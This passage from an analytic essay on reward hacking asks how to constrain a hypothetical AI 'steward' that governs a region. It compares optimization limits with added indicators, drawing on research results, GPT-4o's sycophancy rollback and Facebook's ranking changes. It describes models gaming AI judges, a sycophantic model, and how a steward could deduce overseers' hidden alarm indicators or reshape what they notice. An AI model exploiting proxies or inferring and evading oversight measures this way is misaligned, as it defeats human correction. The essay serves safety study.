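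The second and third rows both use Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but they differ in how long a separate neural network was trained. This network estimates how far the policy has moved, because occupancy can't be calculated exactly in such a large simulation. In the original method it gets little training. When Liu and colleagues trained it longer, political cost disappeared in the epidemic simulation and the true score improved. The same change made the true score worse in traffic and in the tomato grid, so a more accurate estimate doesn't always help.

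The theorems leave out a practical weakness of restraint. An assembly would need an instrument to tell how far its steward had moved from ordinary conduct, and that instrument could also miss things. In the epidemic and insulin settings, the network detected no situations that the baseline had never reached, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

### Avoiding steep peaks in the proxy

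Other researchers restrain training without holding the system near its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a proxy's errors often look like narrow peaks in its score. Two answers that mean nearly the same thing should deserve nearly the same score, so if an odd formatting change raises the score sharply, the proxy is probably wrong.

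Their method, gradient regularization, penalizes the steepness of the reward, meaning how much it changes when the model's parameters change slightly. This steers training toward broad plateaus. They prove a link between steep peaks and an inaccurate proxy, but the proof assumes continuous actions, and language models choose among separate words.

They also study reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's normally fixed reference model with the current model. The penalty then limits how far the system moves between resets, but not overall. In theory, the best policy after ten resets is the same as the best policy under a KL penalty a tenth as strong. In practice, weakening the penalty didn't work as well as resets, which the researchers attribute to resets leading training toward flatter regions.

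When models summarized Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the true judge, a model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1 per cent of its comparisons with resets, compared with 62.2 per cent under a fixed KL penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third, which already won 82.5 per cent.

The next table compares gradient regularization with a KL penalty. The first row gives the win rate against reference answers, with GPT-4.1-Nano as the judge. The other rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems, where either a fixed rule or another AI model determined the reward during training.

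| Task and model size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with an AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

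The KL penalty reduced accuracy when the reward was a fixed rule, because it prevented useful learning as well as exploitation of the reward. The penalty mattered much more when an AI judge set the reward. Without it, the larger model ended up far worse than before training. Models filled their answers with extra brackets and formatting tags that fooled the judge.

The rule-based reward combined correctness with formatting, and unrestrained training overemphasized formatting because it was easier. Li and colleagues found the same problem with brevity. Gradient regularization slightly reduced the formatting reward but improved accuracy. It also spread improvement more evenly across a harder set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 11.7 to 16.2 per cent with regularization. Without it, accuracy reached 15.2 per cent after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 per cent.

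Overseers might also use steepness as a warning, since they can measure it without knowing the right answers. In one run, it rose just as the model began to fool the judge and the model's real accuracy collapsed. A serious weakness, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method may favour a broad plateau where the proxy is wrong, which would make the steepness figure misleading.

An omitted value is likely to create that sort of error. If nobody measures neighbourhood ties, moving residents into towns scores well in nearly every version of the plan, whichever clinic closes first, so the score has no suspicious peak for the method to avoid. With reference resets, the steward could also drift steadily away from ordinary conduct and lose the habits that might have preserved the queue at the counter.

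Ackermann and colleagues chose the strength of each method by searching a grid of values for the best one, which requires a way to measure how good each result is. In the experiment with general instructions, they also used the win rate to decide when to stop training. GPT-4.1-Nano judged the wins, and the reward model was trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to a value missing from both the judge and the reward model.

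### Restraint and better measurement on the same task

The epidemic simulator allows a direct comparison between restraining a system and adding an indicator, because adding political cost to the proxy, with the right weight, turns it into the true reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the system with this complete proxy scored −2.65, while the best restrained system with the incomplete proxy scored −10.24. The baseline scored −12.26, and the unrestrained system with the incomplete proxy scored −29.57. Adding the correct indicator therefore led to a much better score than the best restraint did. But the designers could add it only because they already knew about political cost. Without that knowledge, they could only have chosen between an unrestrained system that scored −29.57 and a restrained one that scored near the baseline. The researchers didn't test restraint on a system with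 the complete proxy, so the experiment can't show whether the two methods work better together.

In their chat setting, Liu and colleagues compared restrained systems that used one small reward model with an ensemble that averaged five.

| Chat system | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five reward models | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Max-Min | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Occupancy limit | 0.06 | 0.54 |

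The systems that gained less on the proxy gained more in true score. The occupancy limit gained half as much as the ensemble on the proxy but more than three times as much in true score. However, it had the advantage of being tuned using the true reward. The ensemble was also weak, because its five models all started from the same original model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles help less. Most importantly, all five models measured the same value, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of measuring more values. Liu and colleagues suggest feeding an ensemble's score into their method, but they tested the two only separately.

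*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests a correction for answer length, because systems trained on people's choices often learn to write long answers. The researchers trained systems with this correction under different KL limits, which restrict how far a system moves from its starting model. The correction changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but quality still declined, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Correcting one known flaw apparently left others for the systems to exploit.

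A common objection to restraint is that it can't repair an unreliable signal. Wang and colleagues' account of proxy failure is consistent with this objection. They blame the compression of many aims into one score, strong optimization, and the way a system and its evaluator adapt to each other. Weakening the optimization doesn't restore what compression has lost. Gao and colleagues' results also support the objection, because their KL penalty only changed where a system stopped on the curve, while a better proxy raised the curve.

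Ackermann and colleagues' results complicate the objection. During training with resets, the reward model became more accurate on the answers the system was writing, although nobody had changed the reward model. Gradient regularization also let a system with a weaker judge match one with a stronger judge and no restraint. A flawed signal may be reliable for only some behaviour, and restraint can keep the system to that behaviour.

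Restraining optimization can work even when the proxy omits a value. In the epidemic experiment, the proxy is exactly right as long as political cost stays at zero, and Max-Min kept it at zero. But Max-Min missed nearly all the improvement that a system with the complete proxy could find.

### Choosing how much restraint to apply

Max-Min requires designers to choose the correlation r, which sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and, in each of five settings, selected the policy with the best worst-case score. This rule doesn't use the true reward, yet the selected policy beat the baseline in every setting. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that designers can tune restraint without measuring everything they care about.

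But the choice mattered a great deal. In the four settings for which Liu and colleagues report all nine values, only 13 of the 36 policies had a better true score than the baseline. In the epidemic, six of the nine did worse. When designers don't know r, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, since 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in traffic and the tomato grid. But those values did worse than the baseline in insulin treatment and in the epidemic, where their true scores were about −19, compared with −12 for the baseline.

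These failures are surprising because a low r means a strong penalty, which should keep the policy close to the baseline. A policy that copied the baseline exactly would have a worst-case score of 0. With r at 0.1 in the epidemic, the trained policy scored about −74,000, even though its training started from the baseline. Training evidently failed to find the much better option of copying the baseline, perhaps because it relied on a poor estimate of how far the policy had moved.

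The selection rule has a related problem. Every Max-Min policy had a worst-case score below 0, including the five that Liu and colleagues selected. If the baseline had been a candidate, the rule would have chosen it in all five settings and missed a real improvement each time. An assembly that followed the rule strictly would therefore never let its steward change anything.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor the occupancy limit offers a principled way to choose r. They suggest, among other options, estimating it from a sample of cases in which people supply the true reward. Suppose residents rate 50 past decisions by officials, and the ratings correlate at 0.7 with the steward's proxy. The standard 95 per cent interval for r then runs from about 0.52 to 0.82, and the penalty at the lower end is more than twice as strong as at the upper end. The assembly could use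 the lower end to be cautious.

Residents who miss their neighbours would probably give low ratings to decisions that weakened neighbourhood ties, even if no indicator measured the loss. But they wouldn't rate a decision lower for removing the queue at the counter if they hadn't noticed what the queue did for them. Their ratings would then agree with the proxy more than they should. The estimate of r would probably be too high, which would let the steward optimize harder than is safe.

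## What happened when deployed AI products changed their measures

Companies already collect user ratings of their AI products, and some add those ratings to what the products optimize. Users can complain within hours, while the region's residents might not complain for years. But a company often changes several things at once and chooses what to disclose, so its account is usually weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment.

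### A thumbs-up signal for ChatGPT

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible indicator to add, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

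The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a user describes a reckless business plan. A candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If approval is added with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 8.5 to 8.4. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 9.2 to 9. The candid answer still scores higher on the main signal, but the flattering answer's lead on approval now outweighs that. *Multi-Reward Hacking* found much larger losses of this kind in controlled experiments.

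OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls its assessment early and does not report testing the same update without the thumbs signal.

Before launch, automated evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs ratings, which training had just rewarded. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written principles explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI therefore knew that candour mattered but had no separate indicator for it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive figures.

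The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and by Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI returned to a baseline when it restored the old model. It didn't need to know which signal had failed or everything the update had spoiled, so the rollback could also protect qualities that nobody had named. The rollback worked quickly because the company had kept the old model, but a region that has closed its village schools has no saved copy to restore.

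For later updates, OpenAI planned more measurement and more human judgement. It promised tests for sycophancy and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers' impressions were poor, even when the figures look good. This could catch problems that no test covers, provided the testers notice them. OpenAI admits that it hadn't made deeply personal advice a primary focus, partly because people had used ChatGPT for it less a year earlier, so its tests had fallen behind how people used the product.

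### Facebook tries to measure meaningful contact

By January 2018, Facebook's News Feed was using the number of people who reacted to, commented on or shared a post to rank what each user saw (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). That month, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He said contact with friends was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected people to spend less time on the site.

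Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Still, the new measure was a serious attempt to capture something like neighbourhood ties in a proxy.

Staff had little more than a month to turn the idea into numbers. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they asked over 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post in response. The resulting formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a comment with at least five different words or symbols. It then multiplied the total by 0.5 for members of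 the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

A substantial comment from a stranger still earned 9 points, whether it was sympathetic or insulting. Many survey respondents said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet even a reshare without text earned five times as many points as a like.

By the company's own figures, the change mostly succeeded. A research note from November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics", including daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. (Tests from August 2018 that Hagey and Horwitz cite instead found that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.)

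In autumn 2018, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed wrote to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading widely while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that Facebook's new ranking had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents attracted the most engagement.

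These witnesses had their own interests, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018 and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for the party's tone. But Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. According to a memo that Metz describes, negative comments were associated with more clicks on BuzzFeed links, and the same pattern held for other popular publishers.

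### Why a comparison group missed the problem

Facebook withheld the new ranking from a comparison group of users for six months and then surveyed 100,000 people. It found no difference in general well-being, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). In another comparison, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent.

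The result for well-being is disappointing, since Zuckerberg's stated aim was to improve it. But it doesn't show that the change was harmless. When a Polish party starts attacking its opponents more often, people in both experimental groups may see the attacks, so comparing the groups can miss the damage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that experiments on individual users also don't capture how publishers respond to ranking. An assembly that tried a steward in half its villages could also miss any harm that spread to the other half.

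### Reducing the weight on engagement

Some of Facebook's remedies removed incentives instead of adding measures. In spring 2020, it reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, this had reduced the spread of false content. A manager then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was therefore judging a fix to its proxy, the meaningful-interactions score (MSI), partly by the fix's effect on that score.

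Facebook also cut the points for an angry emoji from the original 5 to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for around October 2020, to zero. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing *Washington Post* reporting, says that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. Among these cases, this is the clearest success for a weaker incentive. Facebook acted like the homeowner who drops the punctuality bonus, but apparently gave up nothing by doing so. It could choose the right emoji only because its researchers had already studied what angry reactions were associated with.

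Another correction failed because scores had no effective ceiling. Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as bad. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed. A cap on each post's score would have prevented this, much as capped indicators would prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe for KL penalties.

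In updates to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Stepanov and Gupta describe how Facebook went further with political posts from 2021, putting less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share them and more on how likely people were to give negative feedback. In May 2022 they reported that people who experienced the change said they saw less content they didn't value. Facebook adopted the change worldwide that July, and said in 2023 that it was giving more weight to surveys.

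In late 2021, Facebook's leaders also ordered a much blunter change, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by Election Law Blog, the results were that views of publishers Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations to charity through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. About 60 per cent of US users still said Facebook was bad for politics, according to the extracts in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. The company later softened the policy.

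Charitable donations are the closest parallel in this history to the queue at the municipal counter, because few people would think of them when deciding how to rank political arguments. Facebook could notice the drop in donations because it already recorded them, but the drop may have had another cause. The policy put less pressure on users to engage with politics, but it also changed their feed suddenly, and by more than a restraint that holds a system near its baseline would have allowed.

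### Adding surveys and quality signals

Many platforms now combine engagement with other measures. Cunningham and colleagues wrote their review after a workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms represented there already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Platforms also use human raters or automated systems to score the quality of posts and demote things like clickbait.

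Few people answer surveys, so platforms have to predict what everyone else would say. At the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, the survey appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and under 2 per cent of those surveys get a click (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Predictions that weak account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, so a ranking system that optimizes predicted satisfaction is still optimizing a rough proxy.

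At OpenAI, a new signal seems to have weakened an old one. The Kuaishou researchers worried about the reverse, that abundant data on clicks and watch time would overwhelm the scarce survey answers. They gave the survey a separate part of the model so that it could influence the ranking.

The table shows the effect of adding such signals, as a percentage change from the previous ranking. A dash means the source gives no figure.

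| Added signal | Engagement | Survey answers | Unwanted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts | – | – | Views of misinformation −12% |
| Facebook: predicted dislikes | – | "Worth your time" +3.3% | Viral inflammatory content −8 to −10% |
| Facebook Reels: predicted match with interests | +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Rule violations −0.3% |
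| Kuaishou: satisfaction survey, two settings | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | Satisfied +0.9% and +0.5%, dissatisfied −0.7% and −1.1% | – |

The third row comes from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a test on over 10 million users. In both this test and Kuaishou's, the survey that shaped the ranking was also part of the evidence that the ranking had improved. Higher survey ratings are therefore weak evidence about values outside the survey. The drop in rule violations is a more independent check, but it is very small.

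The Kuaishou researchers support their survey by showing that satisfied users engage more with a video and dissatisfied users less. But the more closely the survey agrees with engagement, the less useful it is for correcting engagement's mistakes. Someone could also be satisfied with each of 100 videos and still regret spending the evening on them. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content. That question addresses the company's interest in keeping its users more directly than it addresses users' regret.

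Companies also choose the questions, and several platforms at the workshop had experimented with wording to find ones whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. These questions can give users a say in which posts the company demotes. But choosing them this way tends to favor questions that confirm what the company already measures, so the company might mistake a question that reveals an unfamiliar problem for a bad one.

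The benefits of adding quality signals can take a long time to appear. Facebook removed many of these signals for a random group of users, whose feeds then contained more clickbait. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, and Kuaishou's test lasted seven days. A test that short could have led Facebook to drop its quality signals and YouTube to keep promoting tabloid-style videos.

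The published record probably makes added signals look better than they are. Meta and Kuaishou report improvements in their own products, while much of the evidence about Facebook's failures became public only because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents. Companies may have tried many other signals that failed and never published the results.

### Turning the ranking off

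Platforms have also tested feeds with almost no optimization, showing posts mainly in chronological order. In experiments in 2020, this reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent over three months. It also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram.

The usual ranking used quality signals as well as engagement, and sorting by time removed much of the benefit of both. On this measure, a system that optimized a fairly broad proxy did better than one that hardly optimized at all. A quantilizer with a bad baseline would have the same problem. An unranked feed is also a poor stand-in for ordinary human conduct, because nobody chooses what it shows.

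Neither approach has much measurable effect on broader values. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large changes in ranking typically shift well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. On a well-being score with a standard deviation of 10, that is less than half a point. An effect that small could still matter across a billion users, but only a very large experiment could detect it.

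*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) avoids some of the problems with companies' own tests. Researchers used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 9,386 people on three platforms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five alternative algorithms or the platform's default, registered their plans in advance, and followed people for six months. The paper's subtitle reports reduced polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", so at least some of the alternatives seem to have improved a value that ordinary ranking neglects. But the extension changed only what the participants saw. Politicians and publishers had no reason to post differently for so few readers, whereas their response caused the problems when Facebook changed the ranking for everyone.

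## Whether either response would work for an AI that governs

Facebook followed some users for two years after removing quality signals from their feeds, a long time for an experiment on a deployed AI system. A steward might govern for decades, long enough that the officials whose conduct it started from would have retired and few residents would remember life without it. No study covers that situation, so the case for either response has to rest on arguments.

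### When the baseline is unjust

A KL penalty that keeps a steward close to past government also discourages it from correcting that government's wrongs. Suppose officials have for decades refused nine in ten requests to repair a hostel for migrant workers, while approving nine in ten from everyone else. If the steward treats the hostel like any other building, its KL divergence from the officials' record is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.8 nats per decision. If it closes half of the underused clinics that officials usually keep open, the divergence is 0.51 nats per decision. The penalty for treating the hostel fairly is therefore more than three times as large as the penalty for closing the clinics.

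Penalties on changes to the world have the same flaw. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either stands idle or risks releasing toxins. The designers have to specify what makes an effect bad, and they may get that wrong too.

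An assembly can correct the baseline for injustices it knows about, for example by replacing the officials' record on the hostel with what the law requires. It can also apply the restraint only to actions the steward initiates. If the assembly then votes to repair the hostel, the steward repairs it, however unusual the decision.

Neither limiting optimization nor adding indicators corrects an injustice that nobody has noticed. Limiting optimization preserves unnoticed wrongs for the same reason that it preserves the queue at the municipal counter. Whether this is good on balance depends on how much of what people overlook is worth keeping. Neth's appeal to Chesterton's fence, the idea that there is some reason for the way things are, seems more convincing for customs that people keep up freely than for arrangements that some people impose on others.

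### When the baseline goes out of date

Records of how officials ran the region in the 2020s may be little help in 2055, when the river has dried up for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can barely constrain an AI in such an unprecedented situation. They assume that the baseline is an ideal imitator, which considers every computable model of the officials and gives simpler models more weight.

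We can amend any model that predicts the officials well by adding a clause stating that, from the day the river dries up, they will do whatever maximizes recorded income. The river has never dried up, so both models fit the records equally well. The imitator can't rule out the amended model and only gives it less weight for being longer. If the clause takes 20 extra bits to write, the amended model has about a millionth of the original's weight. A steward that maximizes income from that day on then diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats in total, however long it governs. Always closing underused clinics adds 2.3 nats per decision, so the penalty for maximizing income indefinitely is at most about the same as for six closures.

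Longer records barely help, because events that are both unprecedented and easy to describe become rarer extremely slowly as records accumulate, as Cohen and colleagues show. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. In an experiment with an existing language model, they found a milder version of the failure, which they call bad but not catastrophic.

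Designers could respond by updating the baseline. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing since the start, or with what would happen if it did nothing from now on. But doing nothing is a poor baseline for a system in constant control, such as a self-driving car on a motorway or a steward that runs the water supply, so the designers would have to replace it with the actions of a competent caretaker.

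A baseline fixed at the start also gives the system a reason to undo its own successes. In one example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. A steward that had ended an epidemic might likewise reduce its penalty by letting the disease return.

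Starting the comparison afresh each year removes that incentive, but earlier damage no longer counts, so the rule limits only the speed of change and not the total. If the steward may reduce neighbourhood ties by at most 2 per cent a year, 45 per cent of them could be gone after 30 years even if the steward never broke the rule.

Designers can partly compensate by predicting the future effects of each action. As *Low impact agency* (2023) points out, they have to predict far enough ahead, because they will miss any harm that appears after the period they consider. For example, closing a village school might weaken ties between villagers mainly once the pupils have grown up without knowing one another, which a ten-year prediction would miss.

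An assembly could instead update the baseline from new human decisions, for instance by sending one case in 100 to officials who decide without the steward. Their choices would show how competent people respond to the drought. But these officials would have learned what is normal in a region the steward had already shaped.

Cohen and colleagues prefer an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In the year the river dried up, the imitator would hand many decisions back to people, so it needs people who can still make those decisions well. The theory is promising, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and nobody yet has the tools to test an approximation.

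### Lost benefits and rivals

Suppose an unrestrained steward could reorganize emergency care and save 40 lives a year, while a restrained one makes a smaller change that saves 10. Anyone who defends restraint has to weigh the 30 additional deaths each year against the neighbourhood ties it preserves. Restraint can also block improvements that involve no trade-off. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, a penalty on impact would discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide while it runs the plant, even if it could do so without sacrificing anything else.

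The best argument for restraining only large or irreversible actions is that the steward could still freely make improvements that are easy to reverse, which a limit on all change might prevent. Relative reachability, a method that Lindner and colleagues describe, penalizes an action according to how many future states it puts out of reach compared with the baseline. Selling a village school would therefore incur a much larger penalty than introducing a new bus timetable, because the steward could bring back the old timetable next month.

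But reversibility is hard to judge for things nobody has thought about. The municipal counter looks easy to reopen, since the region only has to unlock a room and hire a clerk, but the habit of settling quarrels in the queue might never come back. Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible change. The region can reopen any one closed clinic, but only until the last doctor moves away. Waiting can do permanent damage too, if wells run dry while the steward seeks permission to act.

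Rivals make restraint harder to sustain. If a neighbouring region's unrestrained steward achieves 3 per cent annual growth and the restrained one achieves 1 per cent, the neighbour will be almost 50 per cent richer after 20 years, assuming both regions started equally rich. Firms and young people may move there, which would weaken neighbourhood ties despite the restraint.

Adding indicators faces much the same competitive pressure. A steward that keeps village clinics open to protect its cohesion score also gives up income that a ruthless neighbour would take. A steward that limits its optimization is at a further disadvantage because it can also miss gains that would have harmed nobody. Regions could agree to hold back together, but each would need a way to check that the others were doing so.

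### Where to set a cap

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that optimization must have a limit, even though nobody knows at what point it starts to do harm. The argument begins with the premise that people can't fully write down what they value, so any objective they give an AI system is partly wrong. Training then produces a system that only approximately satisfies that objective, because data, computing power and the system's capacity are finite.

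People can't predict whether strong optimization will help or harm without a description of their values that they are unable to write. They therefore can't know in advance the point at which more optimization becomes harmful, and if they find it by trial and error, it may be too late to correct a capable system that resists. The paper therefore recommends stopping training early, with a margin of safety, or building systems that lack the capacity to optimize past that point.

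Parts of this argument are uncertain. The mathematical results cover only certain families of probability distributions, and the paper presents the harmful case as a plausible default without proving it. The paper also argues that harmful optimization could lead to loss of control, which assumes that a capable system has reason to preserve itself and gain resources whatever its goal. Some philosophers cited in the paper dispute this assumption. Still, if some mistakes are irreversible, even a modest chance that the argument is right supports having some cap on optimization.

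The argument is much less useful for choosing a cap. A safety margin is a distance from a known danger, and here nobody knows where the danger is. If the breaking point could be anywhere, the argument can't show that any particular cap is low enough, or that a much higher one would be too high.

Adjusting the restraint until the steward behaves well doesn't solve the problem either. Lindner and colleagues warn that when a designer relaxes a penalty in steps, the system may go straight from doing nothing to being unsafe. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, optimization pressure helps people only below about 1.2, so an assembly that raised it from zero in steps of 1.5 would skip the useful range.

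The quantilizer bound suggests that setting the cap relative to human conduct would be more workable. An assembly could decide that a steward may be at most ten times as likely as officials to cause any given harm in parks, and at most twice as likely in schools. It can make this judgement about acceptable risk without knowing where the proxy fails. The approach depends on a good baseline, however, and the risk still accumulates over repeated decisions.

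A trained system may not pursue the objective it was trained on, so it also matters where designers put the cap. A penalty inside the objective is one more thing that training may fail to instil. Limits on training or capacity avoid this problem, but a steward with modest training could still search through millions of plans once in office, so the assembly would have to limit that search as well.

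### How a steward can weaken its own indicators

Adding indicators doesn't require a baseline or a cap, but someone has to notice a value before anyone can measure it. A steward can affect what people notice without meaning to deceive anyone. It might replace public meetings with an online form and close the local newspaper because few people read it. Both steps save money, but they also remove places where residents might have discovered that they had all lost the same thing.

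*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a more general problem, performativity, in which a system changes the environment that supplies its data. The standard example is a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what users want. The effect grows with the system's power, and few systems would have more power over people's surroundings than a steward. After 30 years, the steward would have helped shape what residents consider normal, and their answers to its surveys would reflect that influence.

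Each new target also creates new ways to go wrong. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim notes that whoever adds a metric has to work out how people could game it. He cites an observation that airlines began treating the maximum working hours for crews as a target, so crews may now work more than they did before anyone counted their hours. Similarly, a steward told to keep a clinic within half an hour of every village could move every clinic to exactly half an hour away, including those that used to be closer.

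### Indicators as alarms

Manheim compares some measurements to noise from a car engine, which rarely identifies the fault but is very useful for noticing that there is one. Overseers can use held-back indicators in the same way, to decide when to investigate, without making them targets.

An alarm can respond to a loss that nobody has named. For example, overseers might track how many people attend funerals. Attendance would be a bad target, since the steward could pay people to come, but a steady fall would suggest that people knew fewer of their neighbours. A broad symptom like this has many possible causes, so it is a poor guide to what went wrong but is more likely to reflect a loss that no one thought to list.

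People tend to turn alarms into targets. Manheim gives the example of a reading check for young children in England, which was meant to find those at risk of falling behind but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. An alarm can become a target even if the steward never learns what it measures. Suppose the assembly replaces any steward that sets off the alarm, and the alarm misses a harmful steward 5 per cent of the time. If every candidate is harmful, the odds are slightly better than even that one of the first 14 will get through, and the assembly will keep that steward because the alarm missed it.

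Manheim suggests making metrics harder to game by using diverse ones, keeping them secret, choosing some after the fact or selecting them at random. He warns that secrecy doesn't last, because people can infer what their managers are measuring from what they reward.

A capable steward might quickly infer which indicator its overseers are keeping hidden. Suppose they secretly watch one of 1,000 things that the steward might damage. Each time they approve or reject a plan, their answer can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, so ten well-chosen plans could be enough to identify the indicator. That would take ten years with yearly reviews, or ten weeks with weekly ones. The steward would also start with some idea of what they might watch, because its training would include a lot of writing about what people value. If it ran the region's surveys and registers, it might see the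 indicator's data directly.

Indicators stay secret longest when overseers collect their own data and rarely act on it. But the indicators offer no protection unless overseers act on them, and every action reveals something about what the overseers are measuring.

Randomness works better, because even a very intelligent steward can't predict a fair lottery. Suppose the assembly publishes 100 indicators and draws five at random to measure at the end of each year. If those five determine the steward's reward, a steward that maximizes its expected reward will treat all 100 as targets, each with a twentieth of its normal weight. The lottery then makes it cheaper to cover many indicators, but it doesn't hide anything from the steward.

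If the five indicators serve only as alarms, a harm that just one of the 100 would register has a 5 per cent chance of being detected in any year and a 40 per cent chance within ten. Manheim's main worry about choosing metrics randomly or after the fact is that people see it as unfair. A steward would not object to this, but residents might, especially if the assembly could choose the indicators that made its steward look good.

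### Revising the proxy and stopping in time

Some procedures combine the two responses by letting a steward optimize for a while and then having people reconsider. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, people review the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. If the proxy contains the values that matter most at the margin, a steward that wastes nothing can safely optimize it within some distance of the current state (Theorem 3).

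Proposition 4 requires that the steward be unable to travel further than this safe distance between two reviews. If this holds, every period leaves people better off, and they can continue until the most important omitted value matters as much at the margin as the values in the proxy.

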